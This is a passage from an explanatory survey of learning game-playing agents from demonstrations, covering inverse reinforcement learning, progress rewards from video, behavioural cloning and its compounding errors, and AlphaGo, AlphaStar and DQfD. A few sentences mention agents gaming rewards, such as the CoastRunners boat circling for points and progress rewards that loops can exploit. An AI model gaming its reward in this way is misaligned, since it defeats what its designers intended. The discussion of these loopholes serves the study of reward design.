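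Fu and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which f has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part with h has the form of a potential-based bonus, so it can absorb any reward for merely moving toward good states. The remaining part, g, depends only on the current state. They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment has no randomness, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

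They tested this by changing the environment after inferring the reward. In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go round the other side. Only agents trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, they inferred a reward from a four-legged robot running, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130, against 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy from Ho and Ermon's method scored −59 when copied over.

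Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowers scores when the environment stays the same. On the running task Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. A designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the reward will need to work in a new level.

### Eight recordings of Catcher and Enduro

Tucker and colleagues started from the unrestricted and state-only forms of this algorithm and replaced its networks with convolutional ones, which suit images. This baseline scored some points in Catcher but never did better than random play on Atari. They then made three changes.

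The discriminator had compared the recordings with only the learner's latest 1,024 steps. With so little data, it could tell the two apart by memorising details of individual frames, and its output then gave the learner almost no guidance. The researchers added play from earlier rounds of training to give the discriminator a larger and more varied sample.

The researchers also normalised the reward, shifting and rescaling it after each discriminator update to keep its average and spread constant. They did this because the learner estimates its future return from past rewards, and those estimates become wrong whenever the discriminator changes. They argued that shifting and rescaling leave the best policy the same, which is true when all episodes have the same length. But in a game that ends when the player runs out of lives, adding a constant to every step's reward also changes the incentive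 to stay alive.

The last change was to compress the screen with an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the image from them. Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose small objects. A ball of four pixels covers less than 0.1% of an 84 by 84 screen, so leaving it out hardly affects the average error, even though the whole game may depend on it. The researchers' "pixel-class" autoencoder relies on simple games using few colours. It assigns each pixel to one of a small number of classes, each with its own typical shade of grey, and in Pong it reproduced the moving ball much more sharply. They trained it on frames from random play, which needs no demonstrator. Only the reward network used the compressed version, while the policy still received the full screen.

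The researchers trained an expert on the game's true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded eight trajectories of its play. They did not give the learner the true reward, but they used it to score the result.

On Catcher, the best versions played about as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger discriminator dataset. The autoencoder made no difference, perhaps because the screen is simple. Results varied a lot between runs. On Enduro, where the expert scored over 400, the baseline scored zero, as random play does. The versions with more discriminator data scored some points, with or without the autoencoder. Their agents had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

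The researchers also checked for memorisation by showing the discriminator new recordings from the same expert. If it had learned only general differences, it should have mistaken these for the learner's play half the time. It did so more often, and a larger dataset sharply reduced the excess. On Enduro, the autoencoder with 1,024 frames reduced it further than raw images with more than 16,000 frames did. Yet the amount of data had the greater effect on how well the agent played, so reducing memorisation was not enough by itself.

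This is weak support for the paper's claim that the autoencoder substantially improved performance. In a later master's thesis, *On the Scalability of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning in High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Maathuis (2020) combined adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with three kinds of autoencoder on Catcher, Pong and Freeway. He concluded that the autoencoders could be useful when the state is relatively complex, but could also interfere with learning the reward.

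Using a trained expert was a sensible way to test the algorithm, since it guaranteed competent recordings and a known score for comparison, but it leaves the case for demonstrations largely untested. To train the expert, the researchers needed the reward that demonstrations are supposed to replace. The expert also learned by the same algorithm as the learner, so the learner could probably reproduce its behaviour. A person playing Enduro reacts late, gets tired and changes tactics, so eight human recordings might be much less consistent. Ho and Ermon, and Fu and colleagues, also used experts trained on the true reward, so none of these three sets of results shows how well the methods learn from human play.

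Tucker and colleagues used the term "capability gap" to describe how agents reached human-level play on most Atari games when the reward was known, but on none when it was inferred. They argued that better optimisers alone would not produce agents that do what people want, because an agent also needs an accurate reward.

### Rewards from YouTube videos

Whether the gap was that wide in 2018 depends on what counts as inverse reinforcement learning. A few months earlier, in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) had used rewards derived from human play to train agents that beat the average human score on three Atari games. The researchers described their approach as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. But it rewards an agent for following a recorded route, without inferring why the player took it.

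The three games were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which all have notoriously sparse rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points are about 100 steps away, and random play rarely reaches them. The researchers wanted to use ordinary YouTube videos, which don't show which keys the player pressed. The videos also differ from what the agent sees in colour, resolution and framing, and some have text or a picture of the player on top.

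They first trained a network to turn frames from different videos into comparable lists of numbers. It learned by predicting how far apart two frames of the same video were, using six ranges from 0 to 200 frames. It also learned to match frames with sounds, since Atari games make distinctive noises when a player jumps or picks something up. Neither task requires labeled videos, and both help the network represent the player, the enemies and the objects collected rather than the decoration. Three videos per game were enough for this step.

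The reward came from a single video. The researchers placed a checkpoint every 16 frames, which gives over 500 checkpoints in a ten-minute video. The agent earned 0.5 whenever its screen closely resembled one of the next two checkpoints. It had to collect the checkpoints roughly in order, so it could not earn more by going in circles, as the boat in CoastRunners did. The agent also received its distance from the next two checkpoints as an input.

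| Reward used in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score, with human demonstrations (best earlier method) | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Video only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Video and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
| *Average human player, for comparison* | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

An agent trained on the game score alone scored nothing in the first two games. Comparing raw pixels instead of the network's output produced about 17,000 points in Private Eye and no progress in the others. Aytar and colleagues also tried an adversarial method based on Ho and Ermon's, but it made no progress with such long videos.

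These results are impressive and came from real human play. But the researchers chose games in which the main difficulty is finding the route, so a recording of the route provides much of the solution. The Private Eye players in the videos scored between 101,500 and 101,800, slightly more than the agent. Checkpoints would help less in a game like Enduro, where the driver has to react to other cars that are in different places each time.

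### Rewards from the order of frames

Recent methods try to learn a more general measure of progress from videos. In a recording of someone completing a task, later frames are usually closer to completion, so the order of the frames gives information about which states are better without anyone having to label them.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how much of a video lies between two of its frames. In a video of 51 frames, going from frame 11 to frame 21 counts as 10/50, or 0.2, of the task, and the same pair in reverse order counts as −0.2. The reversed pairs provide examples of lost progress, which recordings of experts rarely contain. During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the predicted progress from its previous frame to its current one. If the predictions were exact, going forwards and then back would earn no net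 reward, as with a potential-based bonus.

The researchers tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, such as opening a window or putting a ball in a basket. They gave the method 100 videos of a scripted expert for each task. Within 200,000 steps of practice, agents succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. They also did better on nine tasks than agents trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rewards give too little feedback before the arm touches the object.

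This is direct evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations can work better than a hand-written one, though for robot arms rather than games. The demonstrators were programs. In the main tests, the agents also received a signal when they succeeded, so someone still had to define success, though not progress towards it.

In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to two Game Boy games, without a success signal. They started with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. They gave it short clips with every frame but the first shuffled, and trained it to put the frames back in order. Without the shuffling, the model could simply rank each frame as later than the one before.

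They then froze this model and used it to score the agent's play. Every 15 steps, it receives the agent's recent frames in shuffled order and guesses their true order. The reward is Spearman's rank correlation between the guess and the truth,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of frames and d is the error in each frame's position. If the true order of four frames is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model swaps the middle two, the errors are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one −1. Play that moves steadily towards completion is easy to put in order, so it earns a high reward, while aimless wandering earns about zero.

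The researchers used three levels of Catrap, a puzzle game in which the player sometimes has to back out of dead ends, and the opening of a Kirby game up to the first boss. For comparison, they trained agents on a plain success signal of 1 for finishing, and on Rank2Reward, an earlier method that learns from the order of pairs of frames. These are the success rates:

| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
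|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | no result |
| Frame order, untrained model | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Rank-Then-Act, model trained on YouTube videos of other games | 100% | 47% | 60% | 20% |
| Rank-Then-Act, model trained on robot-arm videos | 100% | 87% | 53% | 13% |

The first four rows are averages over five training runs and the last two over three. Results varied widely between runs, so small gaps in the table mean little. The untrained model failed, which shows that learning to order frames was important. More surprisingly, videos of robot arms worked about as well as videos of games. The model seems to have learned what progress looks like in general, and little about what a particular Catrap player was trying to do.

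A reward of this kind has loopholes too. Maksyuta and colleagues spliced recordings so that the action ran forwards and then backwards, with no overall progress. When they scored one-second windows, the total reward kept rising because each short stretch was easy to put in order. Windows of three to five seconds largely avoided this. Choosing the window length is a small part of reward design, and a poor choice could reward an agent for going round in circles. In another test, a model trained on a different Catrap level gave a high score of 0.66 to a character walking into a dead end.

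### How much of the gap remains

The Kirby results show the capability gap within a single experiment. The same learning algorithm succeeded 40% of the time with a correct but sparse reward and 7% of the time with the inferred reward, or 20% when that reward was inferred from the best set of videos. The Catrap results show the opposite, since the inferred reward outperformed the success signal on all three levels. But a signal that arrives only at the end is a weak baseline, and the researchers did not compare their method with a dense reward written by someone who knew the puzzle.

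The gap has therefore narrowed but not closed. Aytar and colleagues reached human level on three games chosen because they are hard to explore, and the 2026 game results come from short levels with episodes of at most 64 steps. None of these experiments shows an inferred reward working across as wide a range of games as algorithms with access to the score can play. T-REX takes a different approach to Atari games, learning from recordings ranked from worse to better, but it needs the ranking as extra information.

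Progress is also a narrower measure than reward. In Catcher, the screen looks much the same after the twentieth catch as after the tenth, so the order of the frames gives little information about how well anyone is playing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in tasks with much back-and-forth movement. A robot hand may look the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps from the end, as when it withdraws, one step from the end, so the network predicts the average of 2.5 for both. They propose adding earlier frames to the input, but a few extra frames would not show how many pieces of fruit the player had already caught.

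Methods that learn a reward for progress are unsuitable for training an agent to play like a cautious beginner, because they discard the demonstrator's style of play. Recordings of a beginner and an expert finishing the same level both run from start to finish, so a progress reward learned from either recording would train an agent to finish the level. Adversarial methods do aim to reproduce a beginner's overshooting and misses, because a discriminator could otherwise use their absence to tell the agent from the demonstrator. In Tucker and colleagues' tests, however, adversarial methods worked well only on Catcher, and the expert they copied had no such habits.

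## Copying human play without any reward

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict which action a player took, so the designer doesn't need a reward or a theory of what the player wanted. It is the most direct way to build an agent that plays Catcher like a cautious beginner.

Cloning also takes less engineering than reinforcement learning. *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning requires someone to modify a game to extract a reward, such as the score or the result, so agents trained this way can typically play only one game. A cloned agent can look at the screen and press keys as a person does. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) adds that cloning needs no special changes to the game and no lengthy training sessions, and that the same tools work for every game.

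### What cloning copies

Given N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where the sum runs over all N pairs. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to what the player actually did. Suppose a beginner meets much the same situation ten times and presses left in seven of them. If the network presses left with probability p, these ten pairs contribute −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p). That is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 6.1. A network that pressed left 99% of the time would have a loss of 13.9, even if left was always the better key. Cloning therefore keeps a beginner's mistakes at roughly their natural frequency, whereas an agent trained to catch fruit would lose them.

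The loss also weights every step equally. A key press that opens the only exit counts no more than any other step, because the recordings contain no information about which actions mattered.

### One mistake leads to another

A clone that errs on 1% of steps makes its first mistake after 100 steps on average, or just over three seconds at 30 frames per second. Its chance of playing a full minute without a mistake is about one in 70 million.

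Many mistakes are harmless, since a paddle that goes one tap too far can come back. But some mistakes lead to a state that no demonstrator visited. The network was not trained on such states, so its error rate there is likely to be well above 1%, and the next state may be even less like the demonstrations. Researchers call this compounding error, and they call the underlying mismatch between training and play distributional shift.

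Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad it can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs the player between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that the mistake can spoil. With 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000, the clone may lose up to 100 points out of a possible 1,000. If the episode is twice as long, it may lose up to 400 out of 2,000. This is the worst case, in which the clone makes its mistakes at the very start and never recovers. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the episode, the first figure would be about 50.

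In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone plays, and the demonstrator labels each state the clone reaches with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the recordings, retrains the clone and repeats. The training data then cover the situations that the clone's own mistakes lead to. The main term in the new bound is uTε, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator plays on from there. In Catcher, u is small, because a wrong tap loses at most a fruit or so. In a game where one mistake ends the run, u can be almost as large as T, and the new bound is hardly better than the old one.

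Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a program to drive in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player. It kept falling off the track even when they added more laps of ordinary demonstration, but it stopped falling after 15 rounds of DAgger.

However, the demonstrator has to stay available, and it is awkward to name the right key while the agent controls the game. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used an easier variant in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. A person watched the agent play, took over when it got stuck, brought it back to a sensible position and returned control. The researchers trained only on the person's actions in these sessions, which made up less than 1% of their labelled data. Electronic Arts researchers have also given game designers a tool based on DAgger.

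*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial substitute that needs no demonstrator after the first recordings. The agents try actions the expert did not take and learn to predict what happens next. This method beat plain cloning in eight environments. However, the agents were language models doing tasks such as using websites, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for fast video games.

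### When the length of the game stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra questioned this assumption in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). A longer episode gives the network more chances to make mistakes, but also more examples to learn from.

Their argument looks at whole episodes. A clone can fall behind the demonstrator only in an episode where it departs from the demonstrator at least once. Its expected loss is therefore at most the chance of such an episode multiplied by R, the largest possible difference in total reward between two episodes. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that training with the loss above keeps this chance down to about

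log|Π| / n

up to a constant factor, where n is the number of recorded episodes and |Π| is the number of different policies that training can choose from. The length of the episode does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, the figure is about 1.4%, whether a game lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

If the only reward is for winning, R is fixed, so the loss no longer grows with the length of the game. If rewards arrive at every step, R grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to the game's length instead of its square. Foster, Block and Misra also show that without further assumptions, even methods that keep consulting the demonstrator, such as DAgger, cannot do better in the worst case.

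The result depends on conditions that human players may not meet. The demonstrator's policy has to be among the candidates, and a network that receives only the last few frames cannot represent a player who remembers where the key was. The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the game, which is reasonable if one network makes every decision. The error also shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate if players act differently in the same state. I take the theorem to show that compounding error comes from too little data or the wrong network, not from cloning itself. A designer can't use the theorem to work out how many recordings are enough.

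### The brake light

A clone can also predict the recordings well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem using a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is an excellent predictor of whether the driver is braking now. A clone that relies on the light will score well on the recordings but never start to brake on the road, so the extra information makes it a worse driver.

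In Atari tests by de Haan and colleagues, clones played worse when the screen showed the player's previous action. To fix this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset either by asking the expert or by letting the agent play a few episodes and checking its score, though the second method uses a little reward.

Nobody has to paint a light on the screen for this to happen, because players hold keys down. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing agent from ByteDance, reports that over 90% of the steps in its recordings repeat the previous action. The researchers therefore gave repeated actions less weight in the loss. The first step of a new action counts fully, the next counts half, the one after that a quarter, and so on. They compared agents trained with and without this change:

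| Measure | Ordinary loss | Reduced weight on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all steps | 59% | 47% |
| Correct predictions, steps where the action changes | 12% | 39% |
| Success in Minecraft combat tasks | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in Minecraft menu tasks, such as crafting | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The agent that predicted the recordings better was the worse player, since much of its accuracy came from repeating itself.

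Yue and colleagues argue that scale reduces the problem. They first built a toy version of the braking example, with one input for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three of random noise. A network with no hidden layers did not get any better at ignoring the light, and deeper networks learned to ignore it faster. They then tested their full-sized agents by replacing some video frames with frames from another scene in the same game and measuring how much the predicted actions changed. Predictions generally changed more in larger networks trained on more data, so these networks were relying more on the picture and less on the keys already pressed. But this score kept rising even after the networks had begun to overfit, so it measures how much an agent relies on the screen and is little evidence of whether the agent responds to it correctly.

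### Early clones

The first results on ordinary games were modest. Kanervisto and colleagues cloned human play in five Atari titles, the 1993 shooter Doom and six games released after 2010. The agents learned the basic rules but could not match people's scores. This was partly because players press a key some time after seeing the reason for it, so the recording pairs the action with the wrong frame. DQfD, a well-known method from the same period, used demonstrations only as a start and then trained on the game's score.

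Cloning did relatively better when reinforcement learning also struggled. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a cloning-only entry to an early Minecraft contest. Its designers thought reinforcement learning was too unreliable for the contest's rules, and the ban on extra data ruled out DAgger. The entry came fifth of the ten finalists, from a field of 40.

### Video PreTraining

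The internet has far more recorded gameplay than any researcher could pay for, but most videos do not show which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to infer the missing key presses in Minecraft videos.

The researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than choosing an action because the later frames show the action's effect. For example, if the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left. The researchers used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, then trained another model to imitate the labelled play.

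The labelled play cost about $40,000, at $20 an hour. The researchers estimated that 100 hours, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results. They spent about $160,000 on contractors over the whole project, including recordings they never used. Training the main network took 720 graphics processors nine days, so people's time was probably not the largest expense.

Cloning alone produced an agent that cut down trees, turned the logs into planks and made a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. After further cloning on videos of early gameplay, it sometimes made stone tools but did not collect any diamonds.

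The researchers then added reinforcement learning, with rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that started from random play with the same rewards achieved almost nothing. Human recordings had taught the first agent enough to reach the early rewards, and training on the rewards then improved its play beyond what it had learned by copying. The following year, Hafner and colleagues trained an agent to collect diamonds without any human recordings, though they also rewarded intermediate items.

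### BASALT and the house with no score

The organisers of BASALT, a Minecraft contest first held in 2021, wanted tasks whose completion is hard to detect in code, unlike getting a diamond pickaxe. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. Each came with a short English description and a set of human demonstrations, but no reward.

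Shah, Wild and colleagues, who proposed the contest in 2021, argued that existing benchmarks make methods that claim to do without a reward look better than they are. For example, a researcher training a simulated robot to copy demonstrations may suspect that some of them are harmful. On a standard benchmark, the researcher can leave out one demonstration at a time, check the robot's score after each run and keep the best version. This wouldn't be possible on a real task with no score. Standard games also have few sensible goals, so an agent may do well without having learned what the demonstrator wanted, whereas a Minecraft player could be pursuing almost any goal.

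People compared entries by watching videos of two agents attempting the same task and choosing the better one. The organisers converted these choices into TrueSkill ratings, the scale OpenAI used for its Dota agents, and combined the ratings across the four tasks. Human comparison is slow and costs money, so nobody can use it thousands of times to tune an agent, which was one of the organisers' reasons for choosing it.

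Their retrospective on the 2021 contest reports that the three winning teams used very different methods, reached similar overall ratings and did well on different tasks. The top entry learned to move around by imitating human players, recognised things like caves with a classifier trained on labelled images, and used a hand-written program to choose the next step. The contest attracted fewer entrants than its sister contest for collecting diamonds.

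In 2022, the organisers gave entrants Minecraft networks that OpenAI had trained to imitate human play. According to the retrospective by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), the best agents still performed much worse than human players. The winning team again combined learned parts with hand-written rules. Another leading entry searched the recordings for the moment most like the present one and copied what the player did next until the two situations were no longer similar.

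The contests support the claim that some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to score. They are weaker evidence that cloning works by itself, because the designers of the winning entries wrote their knowledge of the task into scripts instead of a reward.

### Thousands of hours, many games

More recent projects clone play from many games at once. The largest collection is from *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent of the same name on public videos. Some players overlay their videos with a picture of a gamepad that lights up as they press its buttons. The researchers found 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the inputs from the picture. It identified the buttons correctly on 96% of frames and was somewhat less accurate on the joysticks. The researchers discarded stretches with little activity, which left 40,000 hours from more than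 1,000 games. They also hid the gamepad from the agent during training so that it couldn't read the player's inputs off the screen.

Some of the skills NitroGen learned carry over to new games. The researchers kept one game out of training, then trained the agent further on 30 hours of that game and compared it with a network trained only on those 30 hours. In a 3D role-playing game, the earlier training raised the success rate, in relative terms, by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and only 5% in tasks specific to that game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion, that broad training lets agents play more games but does not remove what is specific to each.

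Yue and colleagues paid experienced players to record more than 8,300 hours of play, and released the data along with their agent, Pixels2Play. The agent's test loss falls steadily but slowly as the data grow. By their fitted formula, training on all the data instead of 6% of it roughly halves the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value. At first, the agent predicted the recordings well but played badly, partly because the training videos were compressed and the live game was not, and partly because two programs shrank the picture in slightly different ways that no person could see.

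Game-TARS learned from about 20,000 hours of play, followed by about 2,000 hours in a second stage. Many of the players spoke their thoughts aloud, and the agent learned to produce such thoughts before difficult actions. To improve these thoughts, the researchers had the agent generate candidates and kept those that led it to the action the human had taken, using human play where they might have used a reward. *Lumine* (2025) describes another ByteDance agent, which learned from about 1,700 hours of a single game, Genshin Impact, and completed a storyline of about five hours.

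| Agent | Human play | Comparison with people | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours | None | None |
| Pixels2Play | 8,300 hours | Described as competitive, but not measured against players | None |
| Game-TARS | About 22,000 hours | Beat novices in two of four web games | None |
| Lumine | About 1,700 hours | Finished the storyline at about a human pace | None |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours | None | Learned from labelled recordings, then used in training |

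The comparisons with people are limited. Yue and colleagues rated videos without knowing which version of their agent had made them, but they compared the versions only with each other and used the best of three attempts. *Game-TARS* compares the agent's best result from at least five attempts with the best score among at least four people who had never played the game, and the game paused while the agent computed its next action. In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for small tests like these, such as Lumine's three attempts per scene.

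### Forty attempts at one level of Quake

Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, ran a more demanding test on the first level of the 1996 shooter Quake. He trained a small network, Cortex, on the 475 hours of Quake in Yue and colleagues' data and gave it two minutes per attempt. It never finished the level in 40 attempts, though it got through the opening rooms every time and killed at least one enemy in 38 of them. It died in 33 attempts, and the videos repeatedly show it stuck facing a wall or water.

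NitroGen and the smallest version of Pixels2Play also failed to finish in five attempts each, and usually got less far. These results are weak evidence about the two agents in general. With only five failures, each agent's true success rate could be as high as 43%. NitroGen also had to play through an improvised gamepad-to-keyboard mapping that had no jump button.

In Malyshau's experiments with Cortex, longer training, more examples and a longer view of the past all improved its predictions of human actions, but none of them consistently improved its play. He considers the failures consistent with distributional shift, and suggests collecting human corrections from the places where the agent gets stuck. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, found that models that scored better on recorded play also tended to do better in live games. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues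 compared models of very different ability, while Malyshau compared variants of one small network, where a slight gain in prediction may come from frames that don't matter to how well it plays.

### Telling a clone what matters

Weighting all steps equally can lead agents to miss essential actions, as another Quake test shows. In one maze, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without further guidance, Yue and colleagues' agents consistently failed to press all three. Walking past a button differs only slightly from what the human players did, so the loss barely penalises it, even though the door stays shut. When the researchers added the instruction "press the red button", the success rate rose substantially. The designer had to specify which action was important, which is part of what a reward does.

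In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) tried to control a clone's driving more finely in the racing game Trackmania. A plain clone trained on about 21 minutes of recorded human driving learned to take the corners much as a good driver would. The researchers then had a vision-language model label the recordings for qualities such as whether the car was in the middle of the road, and trained an agent that took the desired amount of each quality as an input. This agent was in the middle 43% of the time when asked to stay there and 37% of the time when asked to avoid it. The plain clone, which had no instructions, was there 45% of the time. The instructions worked best in the first bend and had less effect later in the lap, which the researchers attribute to accumulating errors.

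Dreamer 4 uses a reward more fully. It starts as a clone of play recorded by OpenAI's contractors, then improves through reinforcement learning inside its learned model of Minecraft, with a penalty that keeps the policy from straying too far from the cloned version. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and that it clearly outperformed OpenAI's cloned agent while using a hundredth of the data. It still obtained a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts. The researchers added the reinforcement learning stage to go beyond the strategies in the recordings, which a designer who wants a cautious beginner would have no reason to do.

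## Judging play instead of showing it, and surpassing the demonstrator

An agent that only copies a person cannot learn to play better than that person. This is the main objection to imitation that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues raise in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They add that imitation requires more of people, because a demonstrator has to be able to play the game, while a judge only has to recognise a good outcome.

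A clone can occasionally beat its demonstrator. If a beginner presses the better key seven times out of ten in some situation, a clone that always presses the most likely key will press the better one every time. But it will also repeat any mistake the beginner usually makes, and its own errors compound. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), pure imitation scored below the human demonstrator in all 42 Atari games tested.

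To outperform the demonstrator, an agent needs some other information about what counts as better play. Researchers have taken it from the game's own reward, from people who compare clips of the agent's play, and from rankings of the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations plus the game's reward

The original AlphaGo began by imitating human experts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from expert games, and it learned to predict 57% of the experts' moves in games outside its training data. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, with the result as its only reward. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program. An earlier network that other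 researchers had trained only on human moves had won 11%. With search added, AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0.

Even after self-play had produced a stronger network, AlphaGo's search worked better when the clone suggested the moves to explore, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on one. AlphaGo Zero was later trained without human games.

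Human games mattered more in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 more days of training on the results of games against other agents, it was above 99.8% of ranked players.

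An agent that starts from random play is very unlikely to discover some StarCraft strategies. To use air units, for example, it has to carry out a long and precise series of steps to build them and then control them well, and a clumsy attempt loses to a plain ground army. The researchers therefore penalised AlphaStar throughout its training for moving away from the cloned policy. In some games they also rewarded it for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a randomly chosen human player. They measured the effect of each addition in a smaller experiment, on a rating scale where a player that does nothing scores 0:

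| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Game results only, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then game results | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was worse than the game's weakest built-in opponent, "very easy", which rates 418 on this scale.

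Hester and colleagues wanted a method that would work with a few minutes of play instead of hundreds of thousands of games. Their algorithm, DQfD, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return of each action. It reduces a sum of four losses:

J = J₁ + λ₁J₁₀ + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

The first two terms make the estimates consistent with the game's rewards over one step and over ten steps. The last discourages large weights, and the λs set the balance. The demonstrator's choices enter through

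J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the demonstrator pressed left, and the network values left at 2.0 and right at 1.5. Right plus its margin comes to 2.3, so the loss is 0.3, and it disappears only once the network values right at 1.2 or less. Without this term, the network would have no realistic values for actions the demonstrator never tried, and it might rate one of them highest.

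DQfD first trains on the demonstrations alone, then plays the game while keeping the demonstrations in its memory permanently. It beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games and the worst in 29. Over the first million steps, it outscored the same algorithm without demonstrations in 41 games, and that algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

The demonstrations contributed less to DQfD's 14 wins over its demonstrator than they seem to have. Those wins include Breakout and Pong, where ordinary reinforcement learning already played much better than the demonstrator. In Montezuma's Revenge, where demonstrations help most, DQfD averaged about 4,700 points, while the best recording it learned from scored 34,900.

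In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) surpassed their demonstrator at Montezuma's Revenge by using the recording only to choose where practice should begin. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They started the agent near the end of the recording, where one jump could earn a reward. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recording's score from that point on, they moved the start a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

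Suppose a path has 20 steps, each with one correct key and one that sends the player back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. Random play from the start succeeds about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. An agent that learns the last step first, then the last two, and so on, needs on the order of 400 (20²) steps.

The human demonstration scored 71,500, and the agent trained on it scored 74,500. The agent picked up extra diamonds and exploited a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about. They were novices and had recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. This made the demonstration easy to give, but training on it took 128 graphics processors two weeks. The agent had learned something close to a fixed routine. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time,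 its average score fell to 10,000. The method needs a game that can restart from any saved moment, and it worked much worse on Gravitar and Pitfall.

All of these agents relied on a score or a result to identify which departures from human play were improvements, as Video PreTraining did when it added rewards for items. This approach doesn't work for behaviour that the game does not score.

### Choosing between two clips

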